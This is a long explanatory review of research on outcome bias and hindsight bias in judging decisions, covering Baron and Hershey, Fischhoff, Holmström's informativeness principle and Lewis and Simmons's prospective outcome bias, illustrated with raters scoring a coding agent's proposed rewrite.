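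How foreseeable an outcome seems depends more on how people interpret their own thinking. If they can easily explain an outcome, they mistake that ease for a sign that it was predictable. In several experiments, people who had to give two explanations for what happened showed more hindsight bias than people who had to give ten, presumably because ten are harder to find.

Hindsight bias also depends on people's motives, such as wanting to see the world as orderly and to think well of themselves. After a setback they had some control over, people tend to say that nobody could have seen it coming. When they were only bystanders, as with an election or a sports match, they tend to say they knew it all along. An evaluator is usually a bystander, so after a failure the evaluator and the decision maker could disagree about how predictable it was.

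### How hindsight bias differs from outcome bias

Fischhoff found hindsight bias without outcome bias. His students estimated how likely some endings had been, and knowing the ending changed those estimates, but they did not rate anyone's decision. Baron and Hershey's gambles showed outcome bias without hindsight bias, because the students knew the exact odds and the outcome changed only their ratings of the decisions.

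Outcome bias and hindsight bias can both affect an evaluator who does not know the odds. For example, a coding agent might propose a rewrite of the billing module that is certain to save ten hours of later repairs but has a 20% chance of breaking the tax calculation, which would lose 40 hours. The expected loss is 0.2 × 40 = 8 hours, so the rewrite saves two hours on average and is a good decision.

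Suppose the failure rater, who knows the tax calculation broke, has to estimate the risk herself. If this knowledge doubles the odds in her mind, as it did on average in Fischhoff's first experiment, they rise from 1 to 4 to 1 to 2, and she puts the risk at a third. The expected loss becomes about 13.3 hours, and the rewrite seems to lose more than three hours overall. Her method is correct and she is not penalising the agent for bad luck, but she concludes that a good decision was bad.

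| Rater | Risk she works with | What the rewrite seems worth | Biases that can lower her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early rater, told the odds | 20% | A gain of 2 hours | Neither |
| Failure rater, told the odds | 20% | A gain of 2 hours | Outcome bias |
| Failure rater, not told the odds | 33% | A loss of 3.3 hours | Both |

Outcome bias may then lower the score further. The combined effect may be smaller than the sum of the two, since a rater who has already penalised the agent for taking too big a risk may feel less need to penalise it for the failure. A rater who saw the agent succeed makes the opposite errors, which favour the agent. Her estimate of the risk probably changes less, because success was the more likely result and Fischhoff found that hindsight raises the judged probability of likely outcomes less.

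Hindsight can also affect how raters judge what the decision maker could have found out. About half of the module had no tests. After the failure, this may look like an obvious reason to investigate first, just as the officers' caution looked more important to students who believed that the British had won. A rater who is told that the risk was 20% can still complain that a more careful agent would have known better.

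### Jurors and the bridge

In negligence cases, courts in many countries may judge defendants only on what they could reasonably have known when they acted, which people find hard to do. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested whether people can do it, using a story based on a real flood case. In the story, a city must decide whether to employ bridge tenders through the winter to protect a riverside property owner from flood damage.

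One group considered the question in advance, as if at an administrative hearing. A second group considered it as if at a trial, after ice had destroyed the bridge, and decided whether the city had been negligent. Stetson University's *When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) says participants watched the case as a slide show, with the same expert testimony before and after the accident. A third group saw the trial, but the judge also warned jurors how hard it is to estimate the likelihood of an event that has already happened.

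In the advance group, 24% said the city should employ the tenders. Among the people who knew about the accident, 56.9% said it should have, according to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*. They also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood. Most of the jurors would therefore have ruled against a city that followed the advice of three quarters of the first group.

The higher estimates show hindsight bias, but the verdicts could also reflect outcome bias. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* argues that both biases make people judge the conduct before an accident more harshly. Jurors may also have felt sorry for the property owner, and the lawyers' arguments about liability in the trial version might have affected the verdict by themselves. The design does not separate these influences.

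Hastie and colleagues found a similar shift in another study of mock jurors. According to The Jury Expert, people who did not know about an accident put its probability at 0.34 on average, while those who knew put it at 0.59, although they had no new evidence about the defendant's behavior. The difference of 0.25 is more than twice the average increase in Fischhoff's first experiment.

### What reduces hindsight bias

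Warnings do not seem to help. The thesis *I knew it all along* describes a 1977 experiment in which Fischhoff told participants about the bias and instructed them to avoid it, but they still showed it. The judge's warning in Kamin and Rachlinski's trial made no significant difference either. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warnings have no discernible effect, but that helping people reconstruct how things looked beforehand might. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, disagrees about warnings and argues that a suitable instruction to jurors is promising.

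Roese and Vohs consider one remedy consistently effective, which is to have people explain how things could have turned out differently. In a study by Arkes and colleagues (1988), physicians read a patient's symptoms and several possible diagnoses, such as alcohol withdrawal or brain injury, and then learned which diagnosis was correct. Those who also had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been true showed less hindsight bias, but still showed some. A physician who has just argued for brain injury has some of the supporting facts in mind, and may find it harder to believe that the case always pointed to alcohol withdrawal.

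Asking for too many alternatives can backfire, because people who struggle to think of a tenth may take the difficulty as evidence that nothing else could have happened. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend asking for no more than two or three. They are confident in the method, but Guilbault and colleagues found that hindsight bias was no smaller in studies that used some measure to reduce it than in other studies. Those measures probably included ineffective ones, such as warnings, so the result is weak evidence about listing alternatives.

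Experience does not reliably protect against hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among people familiar with the task, but Guilbault and colleagues, who defined expertise more strictly, found no relation between expertise and bias.

Writing a forecast down before the outcome is known should prevent one form of hindsight bias, misremembering the forecast. There is less evidence that it changes how predictable the outcome feels. Blank and colleagues surveyed 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences, some of whom had preregistered their studies. According to a blog post by Mark Rubin, preregistration was unrelated to how expected the researchers said their results had been (r = −0.01). This is weak evidence against writing forecasts down, because the survey compared different people's studies and relied on their own reports, and preregistering an analysis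 plan is not the same as recording a numerical forecast.

A recorded forecast is more useful to an evaluator when it replaces her own estimate. If the coding agent, or a reviewer, had put the chance of breaking the tax calculation at 20% before the rewrite, the failure rater could use that figure. She would still have to decide whether 20% was a reasonable estimate at the time, already knowing that the calculation broke.

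## When an outcome is fair evidence about a decision

When an evaluator has seen only part of the reasoning behind a decision, the result can be fair evidence about the rest, so ignoring it discards information.

### Learning about a decision from its result

Baron and Hershey accept this argument. They write that if an evaluator knows only that something ended badly, as with a space-shuttle accident, it is reasonable to start by assuming that somebody decided badly. Results are especially useful as evidence when the decision maker has a motive to hide what he knew. A result can be some evidence of the odds the decision maker faced, but not of what he wanted. For example, a patient's death in surgery does not show how much he minded living with chest pain.

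An invented example shows how much an evaluator can infer from an outcome. Suppose that half of the people who make a certain kind of decision are careful and half are careless. Careful people succeed 80% of the time and careless people 50% of the time. On average, 100 decisions would have the following results:

| | Success | Failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful decision makers | 40 | 10 | 50 |
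| Careless decision makers | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| All | 65 | 35 | 100 |

Before hearing the result, an evaluator who knows nothing else should put the chance that a given person was careful at 50%. She should raise it to 62% (40 in 65) after a success and lower it to 29% (10 in 35) after a failure, so she is right to think better of people who succeed. A failure should change her estimate more than a success does, because failures are rarer here and separate careful people from careless ones more sharply.

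A single result is still weak evidence, since 25 of the 65 successes belong to careless people. A longer record is much stronger evidence. Each success multiplies the odds that somebody is careful by a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each failure multiplies them by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. If the results are independent, somebody with eight successes in ten decisions has about an 87% chance of being careful, and somebody with five has about a 10% chance.

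The result matters less when the evaluator has better evidence. If she has read the reasoning and is certain that it was careful, a failure should not change her opinion of it, because one careful person in five fails anyway through bad luck. If she was only 95% sure, a failure should lower her confidence to about 88%.

The same numbers give a rough limit on how far a score should move. The success rater gave the billing-module rewrite an 8, and the failure rater gave it a 4. Suppose that neither had seen how the agent reached its proposal, that careful work deserves an 8 and careless work a 4, and that the odds are those in the table. The success rater should then give about 6.5 and the failure rater about 5.1. The result justifies a gap of 1.3 points, and a gap of 4 would be justified only if the result proved whether the work was careful. Baron and Hershey suspect that people often give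 an outcome too much weight even when they have good reason to consider it.

There is some evidence that evaluators rely less on results when they know more about the process. In an accounting experiment on investment decisions, Brown et al. found that outcome information had a smaller effect on evaluators who had been involved in the decision process. Fair inference would produce this pattern, but so would loyalty to a decision the evaluator had helped make.

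### The informativeness principle

Economists who study pay work on a similar problem. An employer cannot see how much effort an employee makes, only a result that depends partly on effort and partly on luck. A fixed wage gives the employee no financial reason to make an effort. Pay that depends on results gives him one, but it also makes his income depend partly on luck, so if he dislikes risk, the employer must pay him more to accept it.

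*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) shows when an employer can improve on a contract that depends on the result alone. An additional signal is valuable if and only if it adds information about what the employee did, given the signals the employer already has. Economists call this the informativeness principle.

Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), illustrates the principle with burglary insurance. A customer can take precautions that make a break-in less likely but don't affect how much burglars take once inside. A break-in is therefore evidence about the customer's precautions, but the size of the loss adds no further evidence. So the insurer should charge a fixed deductible for any break-in, to give the customer a reason to be careful, and pay for all the damage beyond it.

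The lecture also gives a formula for the best contract when the employee chooses between high and low effort and the employer wants high effort:

1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ[1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)]

Here s(x) is the employee's pay after result x, and u′ is the value to him of a little more pay. That value falls as his pay rises, so the left side rises with pay. f_H(x) and f_L(x) are the probabilities of the result under high and low effort. The positive constants λ and μ reflect what it takes to make him accept the job and to make him work hard, respectively.

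If careful work stands in for high effort, the table's invented numbers make the bracket 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 0.375 after a success and 1 − 0.5/0.2 = −1.5 after a failure. The employee earns a bonus for succeeding and pays a penalty for failing. If his utility is the logarithm of his pay, the left side is his pay, and the penalty is four times the bonus. A result equally likely under careful and careless work makes the bracket zero, so it should not affect his pay.

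The best contract therefore depends on results in the same way as a rational evaluator's opinion does. Holmström showed in 1979 that an employer who can observe the work itself can reward or penalise it directly, so she no longer needs to use the result as an incentive. Similarly, an evaluator who has seen all of somebody's reasoning doesn't need the result to judge it, and an insurer who has watched the customer lock the door doesn't need to know whether there was a burglary to judge whether the customer locked up.

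A better result can be evidence of worse work. Holmström notes that higher output is sometimes a sign that low effort was more likely, and the best contract then pays less for it. Suppose careful investing almost never doubles a client's money in a year, but reckless betting occasionally does. If a fund manager doubles the money in a year, the client has reason to suspect reckless betting.

The principle also implies that employers should use any available information about luck. MIT Sloan repeats the Nobel committee's example of a manager whose pay depends on her company's share price. The price also reflects the wider economy, so it is better to remove some of the luck by comparing it with the prices of similar firms. Similarly, a football manager can be judged by expected goals as well as points. However, Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb argue that a more precise measure can weaken the incentive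 to work, and that the gains from precision may shrink enough to justify leaving some luck in pay.

### Is judging by outcomes an error?

Psychologists have disagreed about whether to call judgment by outcomes a bias. In *Either a medal or a corporal*, Lipshitz (1989) asked Israel Defense Forces officers to evaluate four versions of a military case, in which the decision maker either obeyed his orders or disobeyed them to do what was appropriate, and either succeeded or failed. Officers considered successful decisions more justified, thought they came from better decision processes, and viewed the people who made them more favourably.

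Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, asked when it is justified to judge a decision by its outcome. According to Lipshitz's later summary, they objected that research like his had not established a bias. The objection follows from their 1988 position that showing that people take outcomes into account is not enough. On that view, Lipshitz's officers made a mistake only if they could infer nothing from the case about what the decision maker knew.

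Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that Hershey and Baron's criticism rested on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent. This is the fallacy of concluding that a decision was good because its result was good and good decisions lead to good results. He also argued that researchers can study judgment by outcomes without deciding whether it is a bias. Hershey and Baron published a one-page response the same year.

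It is a fallacy to treat a success as proof of a good decision. But raising the estimated probability that the decision was good, as the evaluator in the invented example did from 50% to 62%, is valid as long as good decisions succeed more often than bad ones. The size of the increase depends on how much more often they succeed and on how common good decisions are. An evaluator who ignores those two figures can easily go wrong, but she can correct this by using them, without disregarding the outcome.

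Lipshitz's other point has had more influence on vocabulary. Mertins, Salbador and Long (2013) use the neutral term in the title of their review of accounting research, *The outcome effect*, and consider separately when the effect reflects bias. They want to find ways for evaluators to use the relevant information in an outcome without misusing it.

Part of the disagreement may come from the word "decision". Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, point out that it can mean the process of deciding or the whole event, including its outcome. People naturally say that ordering the fish was a good decision because the fish was delicious, and they can say so without misjudging the reasoning behind the order.

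In a survey of 282 people in Britain and Germany about two weeks after the 2012 Games, those who thought the Games had gone better also rated the 2005 decision to hold them in London more highly (r = 0.46 in Britain and 0.36 in Germany). Three of the four questions about the decision concerned the process, such as whether it had been fair and transparent, and the fourth asked whether it had been a good decision overall. In both countries, answers to the three process questions tended to correlate with one another and were less closely related to answers to the fourth. Respondents seem to have distinguished how the decision was made from whether it was a good one. Many studies of outcome bias ask people to evaluate "the decision", so it is not clear which of the two their participants rated.

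This criticism applies less to Baron and Hershey because they asked participants about the quality of thinking. Even so, the word may help explain why most participants in the replication by Aiyer and colleagues thought the outcome should count.

### Did participants believe what they were told?

Participants who had good reason to doubt that they knew everything relevant were making a fair inference from the outcome, not showing a bias. Even when told the odds, people can doubt that the stated 8% risk was right for the particular man in the story.

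Cases in which the patient decides give a rough idea of how much this doubt matters. A patient has no private medical knowledge, although he may have some sense of his own strength. In the first experiment and the replication, the gap for patients was about 60% of the gap for physicians. The remaining 40% may reflect suspicion about what physicians knew, or a feeling that professionals are more responsible for what happens to others.

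People may also infer surgical skill from an outcome. In a pilot version of the fourth experiment, participants gave this as a reason for considering the outcome when predicting a physician's competence. The reason is sensible if the physician performs the operation, because a death is some evidence of a clumsy surgeon. The instructions in the final version ruled out this inference.

The gap was smaller in the fourth experiment but did not disappear. For the two operations that appeared in both experiments with the same stated risks, participants rated physicians' decisions 4.2 and 5.7 points higher after success than after failure in the second experiment, and 3.0 and 2.3 points higher in the fourth. The drop suggests that some of the earlier gap came from inferences that the new instructions ruled out, but it doesn't establish this, because the fourth experiment also used different people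 and excluded ratings from those who thought outcomes should count.

The fourth experiment also included operations with uncertain risks, where one hospital study put the risk of death at 12% and another at 4%. A death is a reason to believe the higher figure, but the physician could not have known which study was right. If participants had treated the evidence from a death as something the physician already knew, the gap between ratings after a success and after a death should have been larger in the uncertain cases. It was not significantly larger.

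The gambles are the best evidence against the objection. Nobody can have inside knowledge of a fair roulette wheel, yet the gap for gambles was about twice as large as any average gap for medical decisions on the same scale. Money and surgery are too different for a close comparison of the sizes, but if doubt about hidden information were the main cause, the gap should have been smallest for gambles. Such doubt probably explains part of the effect in the medical cases, but it cannot explain the effect in general.

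### Decision quality, blame and liability

Some judgments should depend on the outcome because they are not about decision quality. Baron and Hershey discuss a 1966 study by Walster, in which people held a driver more responsible for an accident when the damage was worse. They do not count this as outcome bias, since people might have taken "responsible" to mean how much blame or punishment the driver deserved.

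They give two reasons for punishing people more when the consequences are worse, even though worse consequences don't make the thinking behind a decision worse. First, it is usually hard to find out what someone knew, and the severity of the harm is a clue to how negligent they were. Second, even when the evaluator does know, a consistent rule may set a clearer precedent for others.

The first reason seems to conflict with Holmström's insurance example, in which the size of the damage is irrelevant. The cases differ in whether carelessness affects how bad an accident is or only whether it happens. Driving too fast makes crashes both more likely and more violent, so a violent crash is some evidence of speeding. Leaving the front door unlocked makes burglary more likely but does not change what there is to steal, so the size of the loss is not evidence of carelessness. An evaluator needs to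 know which kind of case she has before she uses severity as evidence.

A court decides whether a driver was negligent by looking at how he drove. If he was, it normally sets the damages by the harm he caused, to compensate the victim for their losses.

Some of Baron and Hershey's participants who defended using outcomes seem to have had blame or trust in mind. One wrote that survivors "would not be satisfied by an explanation based on statistics alone". That may well be true, and a hospital should consider it when talking to the family, but it is not a reason to think the physician chose badly.

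An employer can even be right to penalise an employee whose decision she knows was good. In Holmström's model, the employer knows in advance that the employee will work hard, because she has designed his pay to make it worth his while. Holmström notes that she therefore has nothing left to infer from the result. She still cuts his pay after a failure, because he would not have worked hard without that threat. She should keep to the contract, but if she later writes him a reference, she should not hold the failure against him, because he did what she wanted and was unlucky.

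Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, report that supporters of process accountability think it unfair and inefficient to hold people responsible for results beyond their control. Defenders of outcome accountability reply that pressure makes employees look for ingenious ways to control what seemed uncontrollable. Holmström makes a similar point about oil executives, whose pay rises and falls with the price of oil. He advises against removing that effect completely, because doing so would distort their investment decisions. The executives cannot control the price, but they choose how their companies respond to it.

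## Evaluating a decision before its outcome is known

A rater who evaluates a decision before its outcome is known can still guess the outcome. Whether the guess distorts her rating depends on how she uses it.

### When a forecast belongs in the rating

Predicting the outcome arguably does no harm. The quality of a decision depends on the stakes and the odds, and estimating the odds means forecasting. A rater who ignored the chance of success could not tell a sensible operation from a reckless one. If her forecast is as good as anyone could make from what the decision maker knew, she is right to use it.

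In the billing example, the rewrite saves ten hours but loses 40 if the tax calculation breaks. On average, it gains two hours at a 20% risk, breaks even at 25%, and loses two hours at 30%. An early rater who puts the risk at 30% should reject the proposal, and she has made no mistake if that is the best estimate available.

So using a forecast is not an error in itself. Errors can still enter in three ways:

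- The forecast may be wrong. A rater who puts the risk at 10% when it is really 20% thinks the rewrite gains six hours instead of two. This may be an honest mistake about the facts, but it still makes the rating wrong.
- The rater may count the forecast twice. Suppose she works out the average gain of two hours, which already includes the 20% risk, and then takes off another eight hours because the rewrite might fail. She arrives at a loss of six hours. If losing 40 hours at once would be especially bad for the shop, she should put a higher cost on that loss when she does the sum.
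- The rater may give a decision credit for success that it does not affect. Suppose a painful treatment lowers a patient's risk of dying by five percentage points. It prevents five deaths in every 100 patients, whether the risk falls from 96% to 91% or from 9% to 4%. Patients in the low-risk group will nearly all survive, mostly for reasons unrelated to the treatment, so their survival is no reason to rate the treatment more highly.

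### Paying more when success is already likely

The best evidence on misplaced credit comes from *Prospective Outcome Bias* (Lewis and Simmons, 2020), which reports nine preregistered experiments on how people decide whether to pay for a better chance of success. In the pilot study and the experiments that followed, people cared more about raising a chance that was already high. Lewis and Simmons had expected them to care more about raising a low one, since going from 10% to 20% doubles it.

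People know that they will feel better about an expense if things turn out well, even if the expense had nothing to do with it. Lewis and Simmons argue that anticipating this ordinary outcome bias leads people to prefer spending when success is already likely. They call this prospective outcome bias, which means judging a choice in advance by the expected final result as well as by the difference the choice makes.

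The first experiment tested whether people judge an expense in this way. Participants imagined a raffle with 100 tickets and a $200 gift card as the prize. In one version they already held tickets 1 to 60 and bought 61 to 70 for $10. In the other they held 1 to 30 and bought 31 to 40 for the same price. The winning number was 50, so participants won in the first version and lost in the second, and the extra tickets did not affect the result in either.

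The purchase was equally good in both versions because it cost $10 and raised the chance of winning $200 by 10 percentage points, which is worth $20 on average. The 194 people who won rated it 4.59 on a scale from 1 ("extremely bad") to 7 ("extremely good"), and the 209 who lost rated it 3.18, a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations. The winners also started with more tickets, so this experiment alone cannot show that winning or losing caused all of the gap.

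Lewis and Simmons then wrote a simple formula for how much somebody will pay to improve their chances:

willingness to invest = (1 − w) × ΔE(S) + w × E(S)

E(S) is the expected value after the improvement, which is the probability of winning multiplied by the prize. ΔE(S) is how much the improvement adds to that value. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the final position counts. Someone with a w of 0 pays only for the improvement. The table shows the formula's results when w is 0.2.

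| Prize | Change in the chance of winning | Value of the improvement | Expected value afterwards | Willingness to invest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 10% to 20% | $1 | $2 | $1.20 |
| $10 | 80% to 90% | $1 | $9 | $2.60 |
| $100 | 89% to 90% | $1 | $90 | $18.80 |

All three improvements are worth $1 on average, yet the formula predicts very different payments for them. The 0.2 is only an illustration. Lewis and Simmons acknowledge that the formula seems to predict large payments for tiny improvements, and suggest that w shrinks towards zero as the improvement does. The formula is better for predicting the direction of people's errors than their size.

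Thinking about the final position can lead to a good choice. Suppose it costs $2 to raise the chance of winning $10 from 80% to 90%. Somebody who compares the two final positions gets $9 − $2 = $7 if she pays and $8 if she does not, so she rightly keeps her money. Somebody who follows the formula with a w of 0.2 would pay, because $2.60 is more than $2. She counts part of the value of a prize she would probably win anyway as a benefit of paying, but does not count it as a benefit of keeping the money. Lewis and Simmons argue that people do this because they feel a need to justify a cost, and a choice that costs nothing needs much less justification.

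### Typing for prizes

In the second experiment, students in a laboratory could improve their chances of winning real prizes by typing "ab" over and over. For example, typing it 110 times would raise the chance of winning a $5 gift card from 3% to 15% for some participants and from 85% to 97% for others. Both increases were 12 percentage points, and the two ranges were equally far from 50%. One of the 15 draws actually took place, so participants who agreed to type might have to do it.

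People were much more willing to type when they were already likely to win. Lewis and Simmons report the difference as an odds ratio, which is the odds that someone agrees to type when the chance of winning is high, divided by the odds when it is low. If half of the participants would type when the chance is low, an odds ratio of 3.45 means that about 78% would type when it is high.

| Experiment | Participants | What people gave up | Odds ratio |
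|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 158 | Effort, by typing | 3.45 |
| 3 | 103 | A small bonus payment | 2.22 |
| 5 | 422 | Imagined costs, such as a lobbying campaign | 1.48 |
| 6 | 181 | Effort, by typing, knowing they would learn whether it had mattered | 2.11 |
| 9 | 114 | Effort, by typing for cash prizes | 1.75 |

In the third experiment, people chose whether to accept a bonus that would lower their chance of winning. They were more likely to refuse 50 cents, for example, if it would cut their chance of a gift card from 93% to 84% than from 16% to 7%. In the fourth, which used randomly drawn probabilities, 392 people online said how much they would pay to improve their chances of winning prizes such as a mattress or a trip to Paris. They offered more when the chances were above 50%, and the difference was largest when the chances were close to 0% or 100%.

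The fifth experiment used eight realistic scenarios, including the painful treatment described above. In another scenario, a start-up could add a service that did not fit its business plan to attract an investor, which would raise the chance of investment from 5% to 12% or from 88% to 95%. The scenarios are harder to interpret than the typing task because the burden of acting may depend on the result. A start-up that fails to get the money is left with an awkward service and no funds to run it, which is a sound reason to be more cautious when investment is unlikely. Typing takes the same effort whether or not the typist wins, and the effect was larger in that task.

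The ninth experiment tested the formula's other prediction, that people prefer a small improvement in the chance of a large prize to a large improvement in the chance of a small prize. Participants could type 50 times to raise their chance of winning 10 cents by 25 percentage points, or to raise their chance of winning 50 cents by five. Both improvements are worth 2.5 cents. The odds of typing were 2.37 times as high for the larger prize, which fits the formula because participants who type for that prize end up with a more valuable chance.

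### Explanations that Lewis and Simmons ruled out

People might avoid typing for an unlikely prize because they don't want to find out that they wasted their effort. In the second experiment, participants could find this out only by typing and then losing, which happened more often when the chance was low. The sixth experiment therefore told everyone afterwards whether their decision had changed the result. Participants were then equally likely to learn of wasted effort at high and low chances, yet they still preferred to improve high chances. Regret and dislike of waste therefore cannot explain the whole effect. The odds ratio was 2.11, compared with 3.45 in the second experiment, so these motives may explain part of it, but the two estimates are imprecise and come from different participants.

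People might also be more sensitive to differences between high probabilities than between low ones, so that going from 91% to 97% feels bigger than going from 3% to 9%. A related idea is that people treat certain victory as a goal and care more about each step as they get closer to it. Either explanation would predict the same pattern in the answers to two kinds of question, and the seventh experiment asked both.

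Participants said how much they would pay to raise their chance from 91% to 97%, or from 3% to 9%. They also said how much they would pay to enter a draw at each of the four chances. Subtracting what they would pay for a 91% chance from what they would pay for a 97% chance gives an indirect measure of how much they value the increase. If high probabilities feel further apart than low ones, this indirect value should also be larger for the increase from 91% to 97% than for the increase from 3% to 9%.

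Participants offered about 45 cents more to improve a high chance than to improve a low one. The indirect values differed by only about 6 cents, which was not statistically significant. The formula predicts this because, when someone enters a draw with no previous chance of winning, the improvement and the final position are the same, so the formula gives E(S) whatever the weight w is. Extra credit can appear only if the person already had some chance of winning.

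Loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, could explain some of the results if people count effort as a loss unless they win, but Lewis and Simmons show that it does not predict the results of the seventh and ninth experiments.

The eighth experiment tested this explanation more directly. For each of several scenarios, 373 people said how likely they would be to act at high and low chances of success, and how they would feel about having acted if things went well or badly. Those whose feelings depended more on the result had a stronger preference for improving chances that were already high. People whose feelings did not depend on it had no such preference.

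This is good support, but it is a correlation between two sets of answers from the same people. It also fits a simpler explanation, that people do not imagine their future feelings and just find a choice more attractive when it leads to an attractive position. Such people would probably also feel better about a choice that ended well. The two explanations predict much the same error in judging decisions in advance, but they suggest different remedies. Reducing the need to justify a cost would help only if Lewis and Simmons are right that imagined feelings influence the choice.

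### Judging one's own choices

The participants in all nine experiments considered real or imagined choices of their own that would cost them something, and none rated another person's reasoning. Lewis and Simmons's explanation depends on people wanting to feel that their own costs were worthwhile. A supervisor rating an employee's proposal, or a step rater, does not bear the costs in the same way and may have none to justify.

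The first experiment comes closest to an evaluation because participants judged how good a decision had been. But they did so after reading the result, so it measured outcome bias in an imagined case. The later experiments measured how willing people were to act before the outcome was known, not how well they thought somebody had reasoned. Lewis and Simmons speculate that doctors may be more willing to put patients through unnecessary pain when the condition is likely to improve by itself. If so, a colleague reviewing the treatment plan might make the same mistake, but the experiments do not test this.

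### Answering an easier question

A more general theory may explain how a predicted outcome could affect a rating even when the rater has nothing at stake. Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, proposed that people often judge by attribute substitution. When asked a hard question about one attribute of something, they answer with a related attribute that comes to mind more easily, usually without noticing. Kahneman (2018), in the online text of his Nobel lecture, gives the example of someone estimating what proportion of long-distance relationships end within a year. She may answer according to how easily she can think of couples who broke up quickly.

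One test of the theory uses a description of a fictitious graduate student called Tom W., who is intelligent, orderly and not very interested in other people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. A second group estimated how many students each field had. A third group, all psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them.

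The researchers had written the description to fit the smaller fields, so resemblance and size were negatively correlated (−0.65). They also told the third group that the description came from unreliable tests taken in high school. The psychology students should therefore have given it little weight and relied mainly on the size of the fields. Instead, their rankings of probability matched the first group's rankings of resemblance almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.97).

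The better-known Linda problem gave a similar result. Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared about social justice as a student. She cannot be more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, because everyone in the first group is also in the second. Yet 89% of people ranked the feminist bank teller as more probable, close to the 85% who thought Linda resembled a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller.

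Kahneman argues that people like these understand the question. They know that probability and resemblance are different, but an impression of resemblance comes to mind at once and seems like an acceptable answer. When they notice the discrepancy, they change or abandon their answer.

Judging how good a decision was is also hard, because an evaluator has to work out the options, the odds and what the decision maker could have known. An impression of whether things will go well may come sooner, and it is closely enough related that the evaluator may use it as the answer. Kahneman says there is no finite list of the attributes people may substitute for the one they are asked to judge, and a feeling of liking or disliking is a candidate in many judgments. A rater who likes the way a project is going might turn that feeling into a score for the latest decision.

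This is a plausible extension of the theory, but Kahneman's examples do not include ratings of decisions. A test would need one group to rate the quality of a set of decisions and another to rate how likely each was to end well. The Tom W. study was convincing because the correct answer differed from the easy one, and a study of decisions would need cases where the same is true. For example, one doctor might rightly try a risky operation on a patient who will probably die anyway, and another might order a needless operation for a patient who will recover without it. If the two groups still ranked the cases alike, the first group would probably be rating the expected result.

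The order of questions may matter too. In a survey of college students by Strack, Martin and Schwarz, reported happiness with life in general had almost no correlation with the number of dates in the past month when the happiness question came first, but the correlation rose to 0.66 when the dating question came first. Students who had just thought about dating seem to have used it to judge their lives. Similarly, reviewers asked to forecast a project's success immediately before rating a decision might be more likely to rate the decision by that forecast.

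### Imagining how it will turn out

A forecast can also change while somebody is forming it. In 1982 Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the simulation heuristic, in which people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can imagine a course of events that leads to it. Ease of imagining is some guide to probability, because things that can happen in many ways are often easier to picture. But people may overestimate an unlikely event because it is vivid, or overlook a common one because it is dull.

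Explaining or imagining a possibility seems to make it more convincing. Derek Koehler's review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), covers studies in which people expressed more confidence that something was true after they had to explain how it might be true or imagine it happening. According to Tešić and Hahn, researchers consistently find that an explanation for an event increases confidence in it.

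Koehler argues that explaining why a project might succeed makes people more confident that it will, because they temporarily assume success and then check how well this fits what they know. While they hold the assumption, they see the problem in its terms, interpret the evidence in its favour, look for facts that it would explain and pay less attention to other possibilities. When they finish, they do not fully undo these changes. On this account, any task that makes people temporarily treat a hypothesis as true should raise their confidence in it, whether or not they have to write an explanation.

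The effect resembles hindsight bias, except that the rater imagines the outcome. In the billing example, a rater who pictures the new module running smoothly might lower her estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% and credit the rewrite with six hours. If she pictures an angry customer with the wrong tax on an invoice, she might raise the estimate to 30% and reject the same proposal. She has learned nothing new about the code in either case. These figures are illustrative, but even modest shifts can reverse a judgment when a decision is close.

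Planners sometimes deliberately imagine an outcome. In 1989 Deborah Mitchell, J. Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington studied prospective hindsight, their term for imagining that a future event has already happened and explaining why. Their main finding was that certainty mattered more than time. People gave more reasons for an event they were asked to treat as certain than for an uncertain one, whether it was in the past or the future.

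A longer list of reasons is useful for finding weaknesses in a plan but less useful for estimating risk, because Koehler's argument implies that explaining an imagined failure also makes it seem more probable. A reviewer could use the exercise to find problems, such as the half of the billing module that has no tests, and then explain an imagined success as well before estimating the probability of failure. Explaining both outcomes should balance their influence on the estimate, though it would not guarantee an accurate forecast.

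### Do forecasts change what people value?

An experiment on homeless services supports a narrower claim than the one it is sometimes cited for. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), for example, write in *Street-Level AI* that experience of predicting outcomes shifts about a third of people from favouring the most vulnerable households to favouring those with the best expected results.

In that experiment, Kube, Das and colleagues, in *Just Resource Allocation?* (2022), asked people recruited online to decide which of two homeless households should get a place in transitional housing, which offers long-term support. The other household would go to an emergency shelter. The participants went through three tasks in order:

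1. They read descriptions of households and predicted whether each was likely to need homeless services again within two years. Half of them also saw practice examples labelled with an algorithm's predictions.
2. They chose between pairs of households. Half saw only the descriptions, and half saw the algorithm's predictions as well.
3. They chose between pairs using the predictions alone, which showed whether they favoured need or results.

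The comparison covers participants who had no instructions about whom to favour and who chose consistently in the third task. Of the 126 who had seen the algorithm's predictions in an earlier task, 82 (65%) favoured the household with the better predicted result, compared with 12 (34%) of the 35 who had not seen any predictions. The claim about a third of people comes from this difference of 31 percentage points.

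But both groups had made their own forecasts in the first task, so the difference between them must come from seeing the algorithm's predictions, not from forecasting. Kube and colleagues suggest that the predictions drew attention to results as a goal. Participants may also have guessed that the researchers cared about results, since the researchers kept showing them predictions. The estimate of a third is also imprecise because one group had only 35 people. The difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 49 points.

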